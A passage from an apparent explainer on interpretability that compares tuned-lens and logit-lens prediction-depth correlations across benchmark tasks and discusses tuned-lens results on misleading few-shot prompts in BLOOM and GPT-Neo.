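| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The tuned lens has the higher correlation on 8 of the 11 tasks. Its average correlation is 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the logit lens, but most of this gap comes from two tasks, QQP and QNLI. Without them, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44.

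On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the logit lens reverses the expected order, so examples that the model learned late in training seem to settle at early layers. A fixed bias in the lens could cause this. If the lens is biased toward "no" at every early layer, all the examples that the model finally answers "no" get a low prediction depth, however hard they are. If the model also tended to answer "yes" early in training, it would have settled on those same "no" answers late in training.

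The tuned lens's positive correlations are also inconclusive. A translator may output the most common answer when the hidden state gives it little usable information, and the model may also have learned to give common answers early in training. Prediction depth would then correlate with training time without measuring how much processing an example needs. Comparing only examples with the same final answer would remove this effect. This comparison would matter most for tasks such as QNLI, where the model's final accuracy on a two-way choice is 53% and a preference for one answer may decide many cases.

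### Misleading examples in BLOOM and GPT-Neo

Some stage boundaries mark the layer where accuracy peaks before declining in later layers. In 2023, Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts containing several solved examples, and in some prompts the examples had wrong answers. Using the logit lens, they found that predictions from earlier layers were often less affected by the wrong examples than the model's final output was. They could not extend this finding to BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on which the logit lens works badly.

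Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on those models with the tuned lens. They tested BLOOM 560M and GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on SICK, a task about how two sentences relate. When the examples were wrong, accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of each model, then fell to chance at the output. The calibrated accuracy measure corrects for a lens that favours one label on every question, so a constant bias is unlikely to explain the peak.

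The tuned lens's training makes this result more convincing, because the final output here is no better than chance and a translator that copied it would not produce a peak in accuracy. However, the translators were trained on ordinary text, where a state that indicates the right label usually leads to the right output. They may therefore show what the model would normally have output, so the peak doesn't establish that the model represented the correct answer and later discarded it. Testing that would require intervening in the layers after the peak and checking whether the model then outputs the correct answer.
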